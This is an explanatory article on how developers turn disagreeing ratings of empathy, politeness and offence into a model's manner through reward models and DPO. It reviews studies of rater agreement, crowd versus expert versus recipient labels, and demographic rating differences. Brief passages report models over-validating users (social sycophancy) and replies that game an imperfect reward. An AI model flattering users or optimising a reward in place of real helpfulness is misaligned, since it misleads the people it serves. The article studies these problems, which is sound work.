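# Whose sense of tact a model learns when raters of empathy disagree

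## From ratings of tact to a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It first learns from a huge collection of documents, after which it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers then train it further, and much of the manner users notice comes from this later training. An important part of it is preference training, in which people score or compare candidate replies and developers adjust the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic normal, then suggests a quick practice run and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, and preference training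 strongly influences which manner the model adopts.

Many of the raters who judge the replies are crowd workers, recruited through online platforms and usually untrained in the subject. In some projects a language model rates the replies instead. Raters often disagree about whether a reply is kind, polite or hurtful. The model still has to answer, so training turns their judgements into one pattern of behaviour. That pattern depends on who rated the replies, what question they answered and how the developers handled the disagreement.

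### Empathy, politeness and offence

"Empathy" can mean a lasting disposition of a person, which psychologists call trait empathy and usually measure with a questionnaire. It can also mean something in a text, such as words that acknowledge a feeling or show that the writer has understood it. And it can mean a reply's effect on its recipient, who may or may not feel understood.

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, then used language models to score what they wrote. Trait empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in those scores. After their conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated 9% that highly. No human recipient took part, so the experiment compares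 people's trait empathy with what they wrote but doesn't measure how a recipient would feel.

*Are You Really Empathic?* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, took its ratings from the recipients of empathy. Speakers described a real incident face to face and then rated their listener. Listeners with higher trait empathy got better ratings for putting the speaker at ease and for showing care and compassion, but not for fully understanding the problem. The empathy listeners reported feeling in the moment was not reliably related to their ratings. This is weak evidence because the 34 pairs came from only 18 people. It also does not contradict the larger experiment, since a voice and a face may convey a disposition that typed messages do not.

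*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) denies that AI has empathy and instead studies what people perceive in a language model's replies. It notes that human empathy is usually divided into sharing a feeling (affective), grasping another's perspective (cognitive) and wanting to relieve distress (motivational). Schemes for rating text turn such parts into features a reader can look for. In EPITOME, the scheme from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), these features are emotional reactions, interpretations of what the other person is going through, and explorations, which are gentle questions about it.

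Even then, raters may be answering different kinds of questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares four rating schemes. Under EPITOME, raters judge whether the response communicates an understanding, which they can check against the words. Under another scheme, they judge how far the response "would make the discloser feel understood", which requires guessing how a stranger would feel. The stranger's feelings may depend on more than the text, since people report feeling less heard once they learn that a message came from an AI.

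Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, based their theory of politeness on "face", the public self-image that each person wants to keep, an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens positive face, while orders and even well-meant advice threaten negative face. Polite speakers soften such acts by attending to positive face with compliments and shows of interest, or to negative face with hedges and indirect requests. Critics have objected that this picture of the self is Western and individualistic. Many theorists also put less weight on wording than Brown and Levinson did. Mills (2015), in *Politeness*, reports their view that politeness is a judgement others make about whether behaviour suits the community.

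Rudeness and offence depend on the perceiver in the same way. Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness* collects more than a dozen academic definitions and offers its own, which treats impoliteness as a negative attitude towards particular behaviour in a particular context. People hold that attitude when the behaviour conflicts with what they expect, want or think right. Offence is the emotional effect that the behaviour has, or is presumed to have, on at least one person involved. Shouting that would not offend in a football crowd may offend in a quiet street. What people report as offensive also varies by country. Lancaster University found damage to face more often in English accounts and breaches of norms or rights more often in Chinese ones. "Rude" and "impolite" are near synonyms in ordinary speech, although some linguists reserve "rude" for cases where the hearer recognises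 an intention to attack.

"Tact" here covers judgements of whether a reply is empathic, polite or offensive. These judgements can conflict. One reader may see unasked-for advice as an imposition, while another may see it as the only sign that the writer took the problem seriously.

### A reply and ten raters

In an invented example, a user writes that their employer promoted a newer colleague instead of them. The developers have three candidate replies.

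| Reply | Manner | Text |
|---|---|---|
| W | Only comforts | "I'm so sorry. You gave that job years, and of course this hurts." |
| P | Brief and practical | "Ask your manager what decided it, and get the criteria for next time in writing." |
| M | Some of both | "That's a hard thing to hear after so much work. When you're ready, it may help to ask what decided it." |

Ten raters rank the replies by tact. Six rank them W, M, P, and the other four rank them M, P, W. Suppose all ten read carefully and would give the same ranking tomorrow.

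The item is the message with its candidate replies, and the label is what a rater records about it. A label may be a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two replies or, as here, a ranking. Developers can break a ranking of three into three comparisons. A rater who ranks the replies W, M, P prefers W to M, W to P and M to P.

Before doing anything with labels, researchers commonly report how well the raters agree. Counting matches is not enough, because two people who both call most replies empathic will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort the same items into categories. Take another invented case, in which two raters judge twenty replies:

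| | Rater 2: empathic | Rater 2: not empathic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: empathic** | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| **Rater 1: not empathic** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of 20 replies, or 0.70. Rater 1 says "empathic" 70% of the time and rater 2 says it 60% of the time. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say "empathic" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the replies and both would say "not empathic" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which makes 0.54 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

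kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Correcting for chance can lower the score sharply. Suppose two raters judge 20 replies. Both call the same 18 empathic, and each calls a different one of the remaining two empathic. They agree on 90% of the replies, but their kappa is about −0.05. For scores on a scale, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts a gap of one point as a smaller disagreement than a gap of three.

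Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even when some of them skipped items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. It too can account for how far apart two scores are.

Published agreement values for empathy are middling. In the 2025 comparison of rating schemes by Kumar and colleagues, pairs of experts reached a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions. Agreement was high on practical advice (0.77) and on whether a response explored the other person's experience (0.76), but low on whether it communicated an understanding of that experience (0.29). Visible behaviour is easier to agree about than what a reply conveys. A common convention calls values above 0.60 "substantial", but such bands are arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues sensibly compare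 other raters with what experts achieved on the same question. A low value can come from inattentive raters or from two careful camps like the six and the four, and no agreement statistic shows which is the cause.

Somebody then has to decide what the model will learn from labels that conflict. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat this as a collective decision, comparable to an election, and point out that developers usually make such decisions implicitly or not at all. There are three main ways to go about it:

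- A majority vote keeps only the label that most raters chose for an item.
- A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each answer and uses those shares as the training target.
- An individual-rater model predicts what a particular rater would say, given the item and something known about that rater.

Developers can also skip the explicit step and put every rater's comparisons into one training set without recording who made them. Training on these pooled comparisons then combines the raters' judgements.

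### The reward model and direct preference optimisation

Labels cover only the replies that people have read. To score other replies, developers train a reward model, which takes a message and a reply and returns a single number, the reward. According to Lambert, developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model that can already follow instructions. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score.

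The scores get their meaning from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues brought it into the training of AI systems from human comparisons in 2017, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recounts, and it is now a standard assumption, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025):

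P(A preferred to B) = logistic(reward of A − reward of B)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Here z is reply A's reward minus reply B's, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. If A's reward is one point higher, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. During training, developers adjust the reward model to make the observed results as probable as possible. If A wins three quarters of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points.

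Choices about empathy roughly fit the formula. In a follow-up to the 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 150 people picked the more empathic of two conversations. They chose the one that a language model had scored higher 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten. A Bradley–Terry ranking of their choices also had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking built from the language model's own comparisons. But these results are for the whole group. A 75% chance that A wins may mean that every rater leans towards A but sometimes wavers, or that three raters in four always choose A and the fourth never does. The standard version of the formula gives each reply one reward, whoever is reading, so both situations produce the same number.

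Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes replies to new messages and the reward model scores them. Over many rounds, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. Because the reward only approximates what people want, optimising for it too strongly can produce replies that score well but read badly. Developers therefore also penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point.

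Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the score. A reply's implied reward is a constant times the logarithm of this ratio:

probability of the reply under the model in training / probability under the starting model

A reply's reward is thus positive if the reply has become more likely since the start of training, and negative if it has become less likely. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. It needs less memory and computation than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, although the latter can do better when carefully tuned. The choice between them matters less for disagreement between raters, because in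 their standard forms both methods fit a single scale of rewards to everybody's comparisons.

Either way, the trained model writes new replies rather than choosing among W, P and M, and it writes them to people who have failed an exam or quarrelled with a sister as well as to people who missed a promotion. Lambert reports that this kind of training carries over to new subjects much better than training on example answers alone. If raters preferred comforting replies in a few hundred workplace items, the model may therefore favour comfort in conversations that no rater considered.

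Some evidence suggests that existing preference data rewards emotional validation and indirect language. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest ways of coping in place of action. On a separate set of advice questions, language models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and human advisers in 22%. Training on such preferences could plausibly contribute to the models' high rate of validation, but Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the datasets to test this. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that models hedge and soften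 even where people would pay a compliment, yet human judges preferred the models' feedback to other people's in 66% of trials.

Whether such warmth is a fault is also a question of tact. Cheng and colleagues count it towards sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's face. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, argues that this penalises ordinary kindness. Replies written to get the lowest possible sycophancy score on Cheng and colleagues' test passed it, but most of them failed a check for suitable emotional acknowledgement. One of the empathy schemes above would credit Reply W for validating emotions, but that test would count the same sentence as sycophancy.

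## Choosing the questions and the raters

Reply P, in the promotion example, consists of practical advice. Such advice counts as a form of support in one published set of questions, but unsolicited advice counts as a fault in another. Two developers using different sets could get the same description of P from the same raters and still train their models in opposite directions.

The fullest evidence on the effects of these choices comes from a comparison of rating schemes that Kumar and colleagues posted in 2025 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026.

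### Four sets of questions, three kinds of rater

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections, 200 in all. In every conversation one party describes a personal difficulty and a person tries to help. Each collection has its own questions, 21 altogether.

| Set of questions | Conversations | What raters judge | Scale | Crowd workers per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
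| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between crowd workers about an emotional situation | Understanding of feelings; relevance; fluency | 1–5 | 2 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, with one reply | Warmth or concern; exploring the person's experience; communicating an understanding of it | 0–2 | 1 |
| Perceived Empathy | A spoken account of a personal situation, with a stranger's written reply | How far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support; practical support; effort | 1–7 | 2–4 |
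| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a partner who has trouble at work, played by a language model | Merits: validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, paraphrasing to show understanding. Faults: unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions | 1–5 | 2–11 |

Perceived Empathy is the set that credits P for its advice, and Lend an Ear is the one that penalises it.

The three experts were co-authors of the study. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings. They worked from a brief overview and the same questions as the crowd, without the practice rounds that communication researchers normally hold until their ratings converge. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the experts' agreement as a lower limit on what trained experts could reach. But a teacher and a former trainee may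 agree more than two strangers with the same qualifications would.

Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also answered every question. Newer models have since overtaken all three. They agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 compared with the experts' 0.55. The main results use only Gemini's answers.

Gemini's median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 among the experts themselves and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The discussion section of the 2025 version gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the results section gives 0.33, which matches the median of the 21 values in the paper's table.) Gemini's 0.60 doesn't show that it is a better judge than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with each other one to one but compared Gemini with the median of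 all three, which smooths out individual quirks.

### What makes a question easy to agree on

The experts also agreed well on visible behaviour other than practical advice and exploration. Their agreement was 0.69 on encouraging elaboration, 0.69 on unsolicited advice and 0.70 on shifting the focus to oneself. A rater who thinks a supporter encouraged elaboration can point to the question that did so, and another rater can check it.

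Raters have less specific text to point to when they judge whether a reply "demonstrates understanding". One Reddit reply in the EPITOME set includes the words "Being alone is difficult". The experts took this as a weak sign of understanding because it paraphrases what the other person had said, but anyone might say it to a lonely person. To decide how much understanding it conveys, a rater has to guess what the writer had grasped and what the reader would take from it, since neither is in the transcript.

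More specific wording did not solve this. Lend an Ear asks raters a seemingly concrete question, how far the supporter used paraphrasing to show understanding, but agreement among the experts was only 0.43. They agreed more, at 0.53, on the broad question in Empathetic Dialogues about whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings.

They did better again on the question that seems to demand the most guesswork. Asked how far a reply would make a stranger feel understood, the experts reached 0.60. They may have answered from one overall impression of the reply. Kumar and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor for each question, which shows how much its answers overlap with the answers to the other questions in the set:

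variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one question's answers that the answers to the other questions predict. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions the factor was above 10, so the other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation. The experts hardly distinguished "understood", "validated" and "seen", though these were separate items on the form.

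The overlap matters if a developer adds the nine scores together. Reply W's warmth could then count six or seven times, while P's practical help would count once. The total would favour comfort over advice, although nobody had chosen that.

### Why crowd workers give higher ratings

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In the EPITOME set, they found strong communication of understanding in 50% of conversations, while the experts found it in 20%. One crowd worker cited the sentence "I reconnected with an old friend" as evidence of understanding, although the writer was describing their own life.

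Experts and crowd workers sometimes read the same words in opposite ways. One supporter in Lend an Ear wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One of four crowd workers agreed, and the other three thought it validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding. Among the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, 48% had at least one crowd worker who saw validation or understanding instead, while no two experts split in that way.

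Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers reward good intentions. Someone who writes "we all wish things were different" probably means to be kind, and a rater who values good intentions will give credit for that. The experts were applying theories about the effect of the words. Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which most people, asked to write a comforting message, wrote one that was only moderately empathic by the standards of such theories. People who don't write highly empathic messages may not recognise them either. Differences in effort could also explain part of the gap.

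These results do not necessarily mean that the crowd was more generous. Three of the 21 questions are about faults, so a higher rating on them is harsher. Counting higher ratings therefore cannot distinguish generosity from a habit of choosing high numbers.

The gap between crowd and experts also depended heavily on the question. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at 0.70 on whether a Reddit reply expressed warmth or concern, which is better than the experts agreed with each other. Their agreement with the experts was only 0.14 to 0.20 on the six questions about how a reply would make someone feel. A little training did not close the gap on every question. The EPITOME workers trained for up to an hour, with feedback on 100 practice ratings, and still agreed with the experts at only 0.51 on exploration. That figure comes from one worker per conversation, so an average of several trained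 workers might do better.

### What the recipients reported

So far the experts have served as the standard. The Perceived Empathy conversations have a second one, because the people who described their troubles also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions about feelings, their ratings had a median agreement of 0.33 with the crowd's and 0.11 with the experts'.

This could mean that the experts, who judge replies by theory, miss much of what recipients feel. Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that both recipients and the crowd wanted to seem nice about a stranger's effort and so scored generously, which would make their ratings look alike. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and the crowd's scores were also high.

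An invented case shows how much raters' use of the scale can matter. Four people each receive a reply and rate how understood it made them feel. An expert and a crowd worker rate the same replies.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Crowd worker | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The crowd worker and the expert put the replies in exactly the same order. The expert simply scores everything three points lower. The weighted kappa that Kumar and colleagues used is 1 minus the average squared gap between paired scores, divided by the average squared gap if the scores were paired at random:

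crowd worker and recipients: 1 − 1 / 2.5 = 0.60

expert and recipients: 1 − 10 / 11.5 ≈ 0.13

A difference in strictness alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 0.33 and 0.11, but it cannot produce the 0.33 itself. If the crowd and recipients both gave high scores regardless of which reply was better, their scores would agree no more often than chance, and kappa would be about 0. The crowd must have had some sense of which replies made people feel better, unless something irrelevant, such as length, raised both groups' scores for the same replies. Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that the similarity might be artificial is thus plausible for the size of the gap but less so for the crowd's agreement with recipients. Rank correlations, which ignore strictness, would help separate the explanations.

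The 2026 experiment, in which lay people chose the more empathic of two conversations, gives some support to the idea that crowd and experts differ mainly in strictness. Even a rater who is generous to everyone has to choose one. Kumar and colleagues found that the ranking from these choices correlated at 0.75 with a language model's scores on the six Lend an Ear questions. So when comparing pairs, untrained people largely favoured what the theories recommend. However, many pairs were easy to judge because the conversations ranged from the worst to the best in the collection, and no human expert scored them. The people choosing also had not taken part in the conversations.

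Kumar and colleagues also suggest in the 2026 paper that recipients have a low threshold for feeling heard, and that noticing an intention to comfort may be enough. If so, a crowd worker who rewards the thought behind a clumsy sentence is correctly predicting the recipient's reaction, while an expert who marks the sentence down is judging skill.

Matthew Groh, one of the study's authors, treats recognising empathy as a skill in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). He holds that people who have not learned the patterns of empathic communication cannot fully recognise it in a conversation. He also says a model can over-validate, for example by telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you". Recipients might rate that sentence highly and be worse off for believing it.

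The recipient comparison uses 50 conversations, and 0.33 is only modest agreement. The comparison is a reason to doubt that expert ratings measure how supported people feel, but a weak reason to trust the crowd's ratings.

### Patients, clinicians and raters in character

Medicine has more experience of asking recipients to rate empathy. In *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had 51 physicians complete two questionnaires about their own empathy, while 945 patients rated the physicians. The physicians' total scores did not correlate significantly with the patients'. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* reports much the same for 86 physicians in training and 566 patients. The only significant correlation was a weak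 one (0.24) between the physicians' scores for compassionate care and one of the patients' scales. Patients also rated interns as more empathic than residents, who are further along in their training.

These results show that physicians are poor at reporting how they come across. The results are weaker evidence about how well physicians rate empathy, because describing one's own empathy in general is a different task from judging someone else's written reply.

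Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, nevertheless avoided clinical raters because of such findings. They also cite evidence that clinicians miss 70–90% of the openings for empathy that patients give them. To represent the patient's side, they recruited two people in Pakistan without medical training, who read 1,296 health queries and judged whether each should be answered with empathy. After practising on 200 other queries and discussing their differences, the two reached a kappa of 0.52 on whether the answer should express warmth or concern. Like the experts in the Kumar study, they agreed less (0.40) on whether it should communicate an understanding of the patient's feelings or experience.

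Choosing lay raters avoided the clinician's habits, but these raters also lacked a patient's knowledge. Some of the queries described grave conditions, such as complications after a liver transplant. The two raters did not recognise how serious these were, though the people who sent the queries presumably did.

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models support a simulated user over a long conversation. Each user has a persona card with a history, a current crisis and a list of needs. One card describes a 23-year-old who has left a job to study for an entrance exam. She wants somebody to see why the goal matters to her and is irritated by slogans such as "Hard work always pays off". In a small pilot, human raters were asked to study a card until they could respond as that person. They then judged, in the first person, whether each reply recognized the unspoken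 intent, felt emotionally attuned and offered concrete help.

The raters disagreed substantially, mainly because they could not reliably take on unfamiliar personas. When a card described an elite climber, somebody with a rare disease or a person full of self-loathing, they fell back on stereotyped role-play. Individual raters' standards also drifted over time. Zhang and colleagues give no agreement figures, so the pilot doesn't show how bad the problem was or whether better preparation would have fixed it. They concluded that reliable labels would have to come from people who match each persona, which they thought was rarely realistic. The Perceived Empathy question about how a reply "would make the discloser feel" also requires raters to imagine themselves as someone else, though to a lesser degree and usually without a card.

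### Language models as raters

Gemini's ratings in the 2025 study were much closer to the experts' than to the crowd's. Its median agreement with the crowd was 0.30. It also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other. The correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd.

The prompt accounts for at least some of this. It opened with several pages on empathic communication, based on the team's own interpretation of the research, followed by three examples that the experts had scored. Crowd workers saw nothing comparable. The guidance included instructions to "Validate First, Solve Later" and to ask permission before giving advice. A model with those instructions would very probably mark P down, whatever it would have done without them. Kumar and colleagues showed that a language model can apply one school's standards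 about as consistently as that school's members do. Developers who use such a model to label replies are therefore also choosing which school's standards to apply.

Gemini did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions. Two experts typically agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49 on this question, while Gemini agreed with them at 0.17. Dismissal may be rare in these conversations, and rare labels tend to lower kappa, but the experts rated the same conversations and still agreed more. A developer who uses a model to filter out hurtful replies would be relying on the kind of judgment Gemini made worst in this study.

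In the study by Randhawa and colleagues, GPT-4o judged the same health queries as the two raters in Pakistan. On the 820 queries where the raters had agreed on both questions, its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.61 for warmth and 0.66 for understanding. Leaving out the disputed queries makes the task easier. GPT-4o also judged that empathy was needed more often than the raters did, including in 100 queries where it found symptoms serious enough to call for warmth and neither rater did. One of the researchers reviewed 25 of these and judged that GPT-4o had correctly spotted a chronic or life-threatening condition in 40% and had overreacted to vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental treatment, in 44%. The other 16% were borderline.

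In other cases, GPT-4o often mistook physical discomfort for emotional distress. Randhawa and colleagues suspect that Western training data is the cause. Their study used one model and two raters from one country, so it cannot distinguish a cultural difference from the raters' personal thresholds or from a general tendency in GPT-4o to offer sympathy.

Randhawa and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a query calls for empathy, and tested them on queries where both human raters had agreed. Classifiers trained on human labels were right 92% of the time for warmth and 87% for understanding. Those trained on 8,000 queries that only GPT-4o had labelled were right 85% and 78% of the time. A chatbot that followed GPT-4o's labels would presumably console more people who ask about symptoms such as numb lips.

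Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the job that their human raters had found too hard. In EMPA, the model judges each reply from the persona's point of view, using detailed scoring rules and justifying each rating with a quotation. To check that the persona made a difference, the researchers kept 251 replies fixed and reversed the needs on the card, for instance from wanting analysis to disliking it. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, as it should have. This shows that the judge responds to the needs on the card, but not that a real person with those needs would feel the same. Human ratings might have settled that question, but the attempt to collect them had failed.

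The scoring rules did matter. Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with worse ones full of platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The full method lowered the score in 81.6% of cases. A simpler version lowered it in only 25.5% and on average gave the worse replies higher scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the simpler version in one place as a direct judgement without scoring rules and in another as a measure of strength alone, so it is unclear whether it failed because it lacked the rules or because it measured only strength.

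### Preference pairs without a rater

Developers can also build the comparisons by rule, without ratings. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, did this with the Empathetic Dialogues collection of about 25,000 conversations, each labeled with an emotion. For every conversation, they used the crowd worker's original reply as the preferred one and a random reply from a conversation with the opposite emotion as the rejected one. They used a psychologist's chart to decide which emotions were opposites. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to imitate the original replies, then applied DPO to the pairs.

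Classifiers based on EPITOME scored how far the model's replies differed in empathy from the originals, with a smaller difference counted as better. The average difference fell from 0.77 after imitation alone to 0.70 after DPO. All of the gain came from warmth and concern, where the difference fell from 0.95 to 0.59. The difference grew slightly for exploration and for communicating an understanding.

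No one judged the replies for tact when these pairs were made, but the pairs still set a standard for it. The original reply always wins, however clumsy it was, so the model learns to sound like the crowd workers who wrote the collection. The evaluation also rewards closeness to those replies, so it can test whether the training worked but is a poor test of whether the target was right. The rejected replies were obviously bad, such as a cheerful answer to a sad story, so the model learns to match the mood. W, P and M all suit a story about a missed promotion, and these pairs teach the model almost nothing about how to choose between them.

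### A worked choice

Suppose the developers in the promotion example write down that their purpose is for an employee who describes a setback at work to feel understood by the model's reply. This purpose is about the recipient's experience, so recipients should provide the labels used to choose between W, P and M.

The developers recruit people who have recently been passed over for a promotion. Each describes what happened, reads W and M, and chooses the reply that made them feel more understood. A choice works better here than a score because recipients tend to give scores near the top of the scale. The developers also tell them that a language model wrote the replies, because future users will know this and knowing it changes how heard people feel.

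Suppose the ten raters from the earlier example, who prefer W to M by six to four, are crowd workers. Suppose also that seven of ten recipients prefer M, perhaps because they have already had plenty of sympathy from friends. Although all twenty people answered honestly, the crowd workers' labels would push the model towards pure comfort, and the recipients' labels would push it towards comfort with a practical suggestion.

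Besides their cost, recipients' labels have the drawback that only the person who wrote a message can say how the reply felt to receive. The developers therefore can't calculate agreement between recipients on a single message, and they need many messages from people in similar situations to tell a pattern from one person's taste.

Experts have the separate job of rejecting replies that feel good but mislead, such as an assurance that the decision had nothing to do with the user, because recipients are badly placed to catch them. At least two experts should read each doubtful reply and discuss it when they differ, since even the experts in the Kumar study agreed only moderately about dismissal. A language model can count questions and pieces of advice, but it should not decide alone whether to reject a reply.

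Crowd workers could then extend the data cheaply, if they can predict which replies recipients choose. To test this, the developers can show the workers several hundred of the recipients' messages with the same pairs of replies. If the workers pick the recipient's choice barely more often than chance, the money is better spent on more recipients.

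## How groups differ in rating politeness, offence and empathy

The ten crowd workers in the promotion example prefer W to M by six to four. A different ten might have preferred M, particularly if the recruitment platform had sent mostly older people or people from another country. How much this matters depends on the size of group effects, which are differences between the average ratings that two social groups give to the same items.

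### Office emails and Reddit comments

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, measured how ratings differ between demographic groups in the United States, using a dataset called POPQUORN. They recruited 1,484 people for four tasks, matching the country's mix of sex, age and race. In one task, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 office emails. Some emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and the others were versions that different participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Each rater imagined receiving about 50 emails from a colleague and scored them from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). This produced 25,042 ratings with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. In another task, 262 other people rated how offensive they found 1,500 Reddit comments, also from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.29.

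Pei and Jurgens then estimated how much each characteristic of a rater shifted the score when the text and the rater's other characteristics stayed the same. The table gives some of these shifts in points, with brackets around those that were not statistically significant.

| Raters | Compared with | Politeness of emails | Offensiveness of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.19 | +0.18 |
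| White | Asian | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | (+0.06) | −0.41 |
| Women | Men | −0.04 | (−0.02) |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | +0.29 | −0.19 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 | −0.14 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Graduate degree | High-school degree | −0.14 | (+0.05) |

The emails rewritten to be more polite scored 3.6 on average, 0.8 points higher than the originals at 2.8. The gap between Black and Asian raters was about a quarter of that difference, and the gap between women and men was about a twentieth. Age made more difference to politeness ratings than race did.

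Neither sensitivity nor a habit of choosing high numbers explains the ratings of all the groups. More sensitive raters should find emails less polite and comments more offensive, but Black raters found the emails more polite and the comments more offensive. So did people in their early sixties, compared with the youngest raters. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce this pattern, because a high number meant "very polite" on one form and "very offensive" on the other. But it can't explain why raters aged 25 to 29 gave the emails higher scores than the youngest raters did and the comments lower ones. People may also apply different standards to a colleague's request and a stranger's insult.

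Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with an older set of offensiveness scores for the same comments. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with the older scores, while those of Black and Asian raters had correlations of about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that mostly White people produced the older scores. There is a simpler explanation, however. In a sample that mirrors the US population, each comment has roughly six White raters and one Black rater, and an average of six ratings is steadier than a single rating. If the alpha of 0.29 stands for the reliability of one rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of six:

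6 × 0.29 / (1 + 5 × 0.29) ≈ 0.71

Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so if only one White person had rated each comment, the expected correlation would be 0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71), or about 0.42. The number of raters could explain nearly the whole gap, even if Black and White raters had identical standards.

### Fifty ratings from one person

The published margins of error in POPQUORN are probably too narrow. The analysis allowed for some emails being more polite than others, but not for some raters being more generous than others. Fifty ratings from one generous person are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. As a rough guide, the margin of error for a group effect should be wider by this factor:

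√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of ratings per person, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in ratings of the same email that comes from stable differences between raters. If ρ is 0.1, which is a guess, and each person gives 50 ratings, the factor is 2.4, and the margin on the Black–Asian difference in politeness grows from ±0.06 to ±0.15. If ρ is 0.2, the margin is ±0.20, and the difference of 0.19 could be due to chance. At either value, the differences for people in their early fifties and for graduates would still be larger than their margins, but the difference between women and men would not.

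Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but not its politeness ratings, with a separate baseline for each rater. No difference in average ratings between demographic groups remained, and Maurer and colleagues say that the baselines may be the reason. But they considered a very large number of possible effects at once and used a method that pushes small or uncertain ones towards zero, so they could have missed a modest group effect.

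Two of the effects that survived depended on both the rater and the text. Men and women reacted differently to people's names, and hateful words raised the offensiveness scores given by older raters more than those given by younger ones.

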